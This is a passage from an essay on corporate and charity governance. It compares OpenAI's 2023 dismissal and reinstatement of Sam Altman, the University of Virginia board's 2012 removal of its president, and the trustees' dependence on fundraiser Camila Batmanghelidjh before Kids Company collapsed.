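OpenAI's directors also struggled to find a successor to Sam Altman. The Information reported that Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had turned the job down. Late on Sunday, 19 November, the directors settled on Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Within two days, Bloomberg reported that Shear was threatening to leave unless the board could document its reasons for firing Altman, which others had also asked for.

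Meanwhile, Murati, the directors' interim chief executive, was telling Altman about the board's discussions. Field describes 78 text messages that the two exchanged between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30am Altman asked her whether things looked good or bad. She replied "Directionally very bad", and told him that the directors had explained their reasons to her and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. She then told him roughly who it was. She also hoped that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this".

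Nadella met the board too, but he was already on Altman's side. D'Angelo had been trying to negotiate Altman's return, and Altman and Nadella had told him that his proposal did not work. By Monday Microsoft was offering jobs to Altman and everyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Even Shivon Zilis, the former director who would testify in 2026 about her concerns, texted Altman to wish him well and admitted that she had no idea what was going on.

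The independent directors kept their majority after Sutskever changed his mind, because with Altman and Brockman gone they held three of the four votes. They could have gone on passing resolutions, but hardly anyone remained to carry them out.

Altman's contacts also influenced the make-up of the new board. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. Altman had earlier proposed the new chair, Bret Taylor, as a director. McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman. She also recalled that Taylor himself had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him months before. Sutskever said he had no reason to question Taylor's independence.

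### What Murati wanted from the board

Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she also said that the board had not followed a process people could trust, had not been transparent, and had left OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

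Toner found Murati "strikingly unsupportive". By Toner's account, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimise its decision, but Toner thought Murati's public support would itself have legitimised it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and did not realise that her own position would decide them.

Each has a point. Someone facing more than 700 worried colleagues on a Friday afternoon needs reasons she can repeat to them. But no statement from three outside directors could have carried as much weight as Murati saying she had gone to the board herself. She may never have intended to help remove Altman. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had been asking him to lead with clarity. A director who had known her well for years might have learned before the vote that her complaints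 did not mean she would support his removal.

### The risk of consulting people

Every person the directors consulted might have told Altman. Suppose that each colleague mentioned in Sutskever's memo had a 5% chance of telling him, independently of the others. Speaking to six of them would create a 26% chance of a leak. At 20% each, which may be more realistic for executives who worked with Altman every day, the chance would be 74%. Six conversations might be enough to check a story, but building enough support to survive the announcement might take twenty, which would raise the chance of a leak to 64% even at 5% each.

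The directors reasonably feared that a leak could stop the dismissal. They had exactly the four votes they needed, so if Altman had changed one director's mind, the vote would have tied and he would have kept his job. He was capable of doing so, since Sutskever changed sides within three days under pressure from the whole company. Secrecy protected the vote, but it also left the directors with unchecked claims, an interim chief executive who did not support them, and a staff that had no warning.

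A board can reduce the problem by starting with the steps least likely to reveal its concerns. It can first check records it already holds and then question the people who have already complained, since neither step alerts anyone new. If serious doubts remain, it can vote to put the chief executive on paid leave for a few weeks, interview everybody else openly, and hear the chief executive's answers before deciding. At OpenAI, leave would have needed the same four votes as dismissal and a willing stand-in, and employees might have revolted anyway. But the directors could have explained an inquiry without claiming to know its result, and ended it without resigning.

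### Lawyers, inexperience and the staff's own motives

Outside counsel could have checked Sutskever's claims, though no law firm could have persuaded the researchers to stay. Lawyers are better than directors at testing a witness's story, and a firm could have put the claims to Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon within a week. But a call from a law firm would have revealed that the board was investigating, and the firm would have needed company records held by people who answered to Altman. The WilmerHale review had neither problem, because by then everyone knew about it. Routine private interviews with every senior executive would have helped more, because one more interview would not have alerted Altman.

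Sutskever said that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters, and much of what went wrong fits that account. An experienced chair would probably have secured a successor first, prepared an explanation and planned the call to Nadella, none of which requires a wide circle of friends. But experienced directors also bring a list of people who trust them, so inexperience and a lack of relationships are overlapping causes. D'Angelo also had business experience, having run a company himself.

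Toner argued that the employees who signed the letter believed they had to choose between Altman's return and the company's collapse. Some stood to make money from a coming share sale, she said, while others loved their teams or were afraid of what Altman would do if he won. If she is right, the letter is much weaker evidence of trust in Altman than the number of signatures suggests, and better relationships with the board would not have won everyone over, since knowing a director does not replace a lost payout. Those relationships might still have helped with employees who had other motives. A successor they trust can reassure people who fear collapse, and people who fear a former boss have less to fear once they believe he has really gone.

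### The University of Virginia, June 2012

The University of Virginia's board ran into similar trouble eleven years earlier, though it had no shares, investors or secret informant. On Friday, 8 June 2012, Helen Dragas and Mark Kington, who led the board, told the university's president, Teresa Sullivan, that they had the votes to remove her. She agreed to resign, and they announced it that Sunday. Dragas had gathered support by talking to board members individually or in very small groups, so the full board had never met to discuss removing Sullivan. Three members attended the meeting held to accept her resignation.

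Dragas had not accused Sullivan of any misconduct. She thought that Sullivan, who had been president for less than two years, was moving too slowly on finances, online teaching and strategy. At first she told the public little more than that the university needed to change. The faculty senate voted no confidence in her, most of the deans called for Sullivan's return, donors complained, and crowds gathered on the university's lawn. The board chose Carl Zeithaml, the dean of its commerce school, as interim president, but he suspended his acceptance within days. Kington resigned. The governor, who appointed the board's members, then threatened to ask all of them to resign if they did not settle the matter. On 26 June they voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan.

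The case weakens explanations that rely on circumstances peculiar to OpenAI. Professors had no shares to sell, and those with tenure had little reason to fear Sullivan, yet they still rebelled. Dragas was an experienced business executive who had served on the board for four years. She had no source to protect, so she could have discussed her criticisms with deans and professors for months without endangering anyone. The American Association of University Professors investigated and, in 2013, blamed the board for not understanding the institution or engaging with its faculty and administrators. The association represents professors and could be expected to take their side, but the board's unanimous reversal makes its criticism hard to dismiss.

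Both boards are famous because they failed, and people seldom write about a board that removes its chief executive smoothly. Outsiders know why the struggling Israeli chief executive left quietly for another post only because Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied his board's minutes.

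## Fundraising: when the money follows the chief executive

Donors complained when the University of Virginia's board removed its president, but the university could still pay its staff because it also had tuition fees, state funding and an endowment. A charity that depends on gifts won by its chief executive may be unable to pay its staff if its board removes that person.

### Directors as a source of money

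Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In this theory, power over an organisation comes from controlling anything it needs, whether money, materials or official permission. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) traces this idea of power to Emerson and ranks the theory's remedies for dependence from least to most constraining: finding more suppliers, joining a trade association, forming an alliance, giving an important supplier a seat on the board, and buying the supplier.

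In this theory, organisations appoint directors partly to get resources. A start-up puts a venture capitalist on its board, and a company that lives on government contracts recruits a former senator. Davis and Cobb call this "trading sovereignty for support", because the new director gains a say in decisions and a reason to want the organisation to survive. A charity makes the same bargain when it invites a rich donor to join its board.

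The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Early studies compared whole industries, and patterns among industries may not hold for the companies within them. By the 1990s, American companies seldom gave board seats to their bankers or main suppliers, partly because directors owe loyalty to the company whose board they sit on. The theory may fit charities better, because donors usually share the charity's goals, while suppliers want higher prices.

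A chief executive who raises the money herself upsets this arrangement. She is already inside the organisation and doesn't own the money, but the people who do may give it because they trust her. The directors meant to counterbalance her may also have joined at her invitation. Hillman, Withers and Collins (2009), in a review also called *Resource Dependence Theory*, list changing the chief executive among Pfeffer and Salancik's five ways to reduce dependence. That works if the funders would prefer somebody else. If they are loyal to the present chief executive, replacing her could cost the organisation its income.

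### How charity boards rate their own fundraising

BoardSource has surveyed American charity boards since 1994, most recently between June and August 2026. Any chief executive or chair could take part, according to its *Survey collection*, so the respondents are not a random sample. In the previous round, in 2023, boards rated themselves strongest at oversight and looking after the mission. Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026) reports that they were not strong at fundraising and gave strategy a higher priority.

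The rating for oversight may be too high. Directors who leave fundraising to the chief executive can supervise her carefully in ordinary months but still be unable to act on what they find.

When Leading Edge surveyed 304 chief executives of Jewish nonprofits in May 2023, they thought many boards could do better at both fundraising and planning for the chief executive's succession. These two weaknesses make each other worse, because a board with no successor in mind has nobody to introduce to its donors. Many directors also dislike asking for money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees Don't Do Enough to Help Charities Raise Money, Study Finds* (2007) reported that only 40% felt comfortable doing it. But pushing them harder has a drawback. Nonprofit Law Blog lists a finding from 2021 that boards that put fundraising above everything else did so to the detriment of strategy and impact.

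These surveys do not track a charity's donations after its leader leaves. Comparing income before and after would be misleading anyway, because some leaders leave when income is already falling, and a popular founder may wait for a good year to retire. Sudden deaths would be a fairer test, as they were in the research on directors who were friends of the chief executive. But donors might give generously in memory of a leader who died, yet stop giving if the board had dismissed that leader. Directors considering a dismissal therefore have to rely mostly on their own list of donors and what they know about why each one gives.

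### How long a reserve lasts

Suppose a charity spends $20 million a year, raises the same amount and holds $5 million in reserve. If 60% of its income leaves with the chief executive, it loses $1 million a month and the reserve lasts five months. If 20% leaves, it loses about $333,000 a month and the reserve lasts fifteen months.

The board would presumably respond. Assume that it can cut spending by 15%, which saves $250,000 a month but takes three months to arrange. Assume also that new donors give $100,000 in the fourth month, $200,000 in the fifth, and so on until they fill the gap.

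| Board's response | 60% of income leaves | 20% of income leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reserve lasts 5 months | Reserve lasts 15 months |
| Spending cut only | 5.7 months | 51 months |
| New donors only | 5.4 months | Never runs out; lowest point is $3.6 million |
| Both | 7 months | Never runs out; lowest point is $4 million |

The spending cut gives the organization three more years if the loss is small, but only about three more weeks if it is large. Redundancy payments of $500,000 would eliminate even those three weeks.

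With both measures, the charity that lost 60% of its income nearly survives. It runs out of money at the end of the seventh month, but its new donors would have closed the gap by the eleventh. It needed another $450,000, which a bank or a loyal donor might have lent. The board could try to arrange this loan before it dismisses the chief executive, though the lender would want to know what it was for.

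Donors may also leave gradually. If the 60% loss builds up evenly over a year, the reserve lasts about ten and a half months without cuts or new donors. The percentage is the hardest figure to obtain, because the chief executive knows the donors best and has a reason to exaggerate their loyalty to her.

### Kids Company

The psychotherapist Camila Batmanghelidjh founded the charity Kids Company in 1996 as a drop-in centre under railway arches in London. It grew to support vulnerable children and young people in London, Bristol and Liverpool, and its policy was never to turn away a child in need. It closed in August 2015. *Re Keeping Kids Company* (Falk, 2021), the High Court judgment that followed a ten-week trial, gives the most detailed account of its finances.

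Central government gave Kids Company at least £42 million over the years. Private donors gave more, and in 2013 they supplied 77% of its income. Its trustees, as British charities call their directors, helped raise money. Francesca Robinson, who ran a recruitment company, set up a committee whose annual gala raised nearly £1 million in 2014. The charity also had about 18 fundraising staff. But Falk found that the charity relied heavily on Batmanghelidjh's "phenomenal fundraising ability", often to cover an immediate shortage of cash.

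Batmanghelidjh had unusual access to ministers. In September 2013 she and Robinson visited 10 Downing Street, where an adviser to Prime Minister David Cameron immediately agreed to another £500,000. In January 2014 Cameron wrote to Batmanghelidjh that he had asked a minister to help Kids Company reach "a sustainable financial footing", and signed the letter "David". When a grant was about to end, the charity typically warned ministers and the press that it would have to close services, and ministers then asked officials to find more money.

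In July 2014 the two women met another minister, Oliver Letwin, to ask for about £20 million a year. Batmanghelidjh told the trustees that Letwin would "make this happen". Robinson reported that the meeting had gone as well as it could have without a promise. The trustees believed Robinson, so having a trustee at the meeting gave them a check on what the chief executive told them. They were still too hopeful, as several thought £10 million was realistic and the next annual grant was £4.3 million.

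They had no such check in November, when Batmanghelidjh asked a businessman, David Kendrick, for £1 million. She appears to have included the money in an income forecast that went to the finance committee on 21 November. The next day Kendrick's assistant wrote that he could not provide it. Batmanghelidjh did not tell the board when it met on 26 November.

The trustees knew about the larger risks. Auditors had warned them about low reserves for three years running. In a review of the board's work in late 2013, Vincent O'Brien, an accountant, wrote that the trustees' "real influence over decision-taking" was limited and asked whether the chief executive was too dominant. A summary of several trustees' views called the finances a "white knuckle ride", but added that the charity had always met the challenge.

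By December 2014 the trustees had concluded that Batmanghelidjh could not remain chief executive permanently, but they kept her because they thought the charity could not manage without her fundraising. The chair, Alan Yentob, a BBC executive, told the court that forcing her out then would have been "reckless and counter-productive". In January 2015 she objected to new spending controls. She reminded four trustees by email that she had to raise almost £24 million a year, and wrote that anyone who wanted to manage things should come in daily and take full responsibility for finding the money. Falk thought the Official Receiver, the government official who brought the case, made too much of this email, since Batmanghelidjh did reluctantly accept controls. The email is still a clear example of a chief executive citing the money she raises as a reason for directors to leave her alone.

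A rough calculation suggests that the trustees were right about the danger. If half of the £14.8 million that private donors gave in 2013 had left with her, the charity would have lost about £617,000 a month. Its free reserves at the end of that year were £434,000, enough to cover the loss for three weeks. The charity's own manual set a reserves target of three months' spending, which would have covered it for about nine months. The loss might have come more slowly. Only 74 of the 208 major donors in 2013 had also been major donors in 2012, so Kids Company depended more on someone who could win new donors every year than on keeping existing ones.

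The funders disagreed about whether she should stay as chief executive. The Cabinet Office, a government department, would provide £3 million for a restructuring only if she gave up the post. The philanthropist leading the private side of the rescue preferred to keep her in it for a transitional period. She signed the papers changing her role on 28 July, and the grant arrived two days later. On 31 July the press reported a police investigation into alleged sexual abuse at the charity, and the charity closed on 5 August. The police ended their investigation in January 2016, having found no evidence of crime or of failures to protect children.

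### Three official verdicts

*The collapse of Kids Company* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, held the charity's trustees primarily responsible. It accused them of "negligent financial management" and said they had relied on "wishful thinking". It also blamed successive governments, whose emergency grants had removed any incentive for the charity to change.

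The Official Receiver then tried to have the trustees and Batmanghelidjh disqualified from running companies. Falk rejected the claim in 2021. She found that the trustees had made honest decisions within a reasonable range, and that the restructuring would probably have succeeded without the unfounded allegations. Even three months' reserves would have been far too little to keep the charity going through the police investigation. Falk thought the decision to keep Batmanghelidjh reflected the reality of dealing with a strong-willed person whom the charity could not risk alienating, and did not see it as a sign that Batmanghelidjh dominated the board.

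The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, took a position between the two in 2022. Its *Official report criticises former trustees of Kids Company* lists reliance on one person for fundraising among the features of a "high risk business model". The commission's only formal finding of mismanagement concerned late payments to workers, the tax authority and other creditors, but it also thought the trustees should have acted sooner. The trustees rejected the finding, according to the BBC's *Kids Company was mismanaged, Charity Commission finds*, and Batmanghelidjh called the report a "travesty", according to The Independent's *Kids Company operated high-risk business model, says Charity Commission*.

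She challenged the report in court, and a colleague continued the case after her death in 2024. In *R (Kerman) v The Charity Commission*, Sheldon (2025) found two passages irrational. One implied that higher reserves could have saved the charity from insolvency, a claim Falk had rejected. The other left out Falk's finding that the trustees had properly scrutinised spending on the most expensive clients. Sheldon upheld the finding of mismanagement, and the commission amended its report.

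These verdicts conflict less than the headlines did, because the court asked whether anyone was unfit to be a director, which is much harder to prove than mismanagement. None of them fully addresses the trustees' dependence on their chief executive. Falk argued persuasively that a larger reserve would not have saved the charity from the police investigation. But it could have let the trustees replace her months earlier, when the threat was losing donors rather than a scandal. By December 2014 they probably had no good alternative to keeping her, partly because for years they had chosen to spend money on children instead of building a reserve. That choice was defensible for a children's charity, but it made them more dependent on her.

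### OpenAI, from donations to $175 billion

OpenAI first lost an important source of money in 2017, when Musk suspended his quarterly donations. The loss did not involve Altman. Altman testified that it left OpenAI "on a shoestring", with very little cash, according to Robertson and colleagues. In 2018 OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million and got just under half of that. Its major donors included foundations linked to Reid Hoffman and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as well as Amazon's cloud business and Alameda Research, the trading firm of the since-convicted cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

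OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, created in 2019, could take investment, and Microsoft committed $1 billion that year, another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Semafor, a news website, reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that much of that investment was in the form of computing power. Microsoft could therefore put pressure on the board by withholding the rest, without asking for anything back.

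The staff had money at stake too. In November 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. An engineer hoping to sell $2 million of shares would have had good reason to want him back even if she had never met him.

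At the trial in May 2026, Altman said OpenAI had raised about $175 billion in investment. Microsoft's $13 billion is about 7% of that, and OpenAI raised nearly all the rest after he had defeated the board that dismissed him. Those later investors knew he was staying, so their decision to invest is weak evidence of what they would have done if he had left.

Altman was already one of OpenAI's leaders in 2018, when it missed its fundraising target by half. It began to raise billions only once it could offer investors a return, and it raised far more once it had a popular product. This suggests that the company's legal form and technology mattered more than his persuasiveness, though he may also have become better at fundraising, and OpenAI still needed someone to negotiate with Microsoft.

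Microsoft's first response to the dismissal also suggests that its funding of OpenAI did not depend on Altman alone. On 17 November, Satya Nadella publicly committed Microsoft to its partnership with OpenAI and to Mira Murati, the interim chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the staff only later. It already had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, so it mainly stood to lose the people who could build the next version. Altman's influence over that funding in November 2023 thus seems to have come largely from employees who were ready to leave with him.

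Murati announced in September 2024 that she was leaving, four months after Ilya Sutskever had left, and about a week later OpenAI completed a $6.6 billion investment round. Investors evidently did not think the company depended on either of them. But Sutskever raised $1 billion for a new company that September, and Murati raised $2 billion for hers in 2025. Investors in AI do follow individuals, and they would have followed others at OpenAI besides Altman. A successor could probably have raised money with a few months to prepare and the staff's support, but the directors had neither.

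### Whether fundraisers silence their boards

Dependence on a fundraiser could make directors ask fewer questions or make them less willing to dismiss her. The evidence from Kids Company is much stronger for the second effect. Its finance committee met at least nine times a year, examined spending on individual clients and had what Robinson called "spiky" discussions. But one trustee after another testified that they had kept Batmanghelidjh in her post because of the money she raised. They were defending themselves in court, so they had reason to present the decision as a reasoned judgment about fundraising rather than timidity. However, notes from early 2014 about finding a partner for her already described her as the charity's "most valuable asset".

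OpenAI's directors are a counterexample, since they dismissed Altman even though billions of dollars might depend on him. Toner said that the board existed to provide independent oversight and was "not just like, you know, helping the CEO to raise more money", according to Transformer. In Emerson's terms, the directors depended less on Altman because they cared less about what he could provide. But employees and investors cared a great deal and had the means to reverse the decision, so financial dependence helped to bring him back.

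Large funders may also make up for a timid board by scrutinising the charity themselves, as some of Kids Company's did. One lender refused to keep supporting it, partly because it had no reserves. Other supporters wanted new trustees and a chief operating officer who could stand up to Batmanghelidjh. The government commissioned an outside review before paying the extra £500,000 promised in Downing Street, and in 2015 the Cabinet Office insisted on the change of chief executive that the trustees had put off.

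That scrutiny came very late, though. A funder who admires the chief executive can be as reluctant to challenge her as her own board is. Officials had worried about the charity's finances since 2002, but the government attached no conditions about financial management to its grants until 2015. In June of that year ministers overrode their officials' advice and approved the final £3 million. The House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee concluded that officials had made their decisions against a background of support from prime ministers.

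OpenAI's investors examined the company, but their interests differed from those of its charity. Investors in the October 2024 round could reclaim their money if OpenAI did not convert its for-profit arm within two years, and the Japanese investor SoftBank could halve a $40 billion commitment made in 2025 if the conversion came too late. The conversion removed the cap on investors' returns. Investors had good reason to check whether Altman was spending their money well, but much less reason to check whether he had told the charity's directors about a safety test in India.
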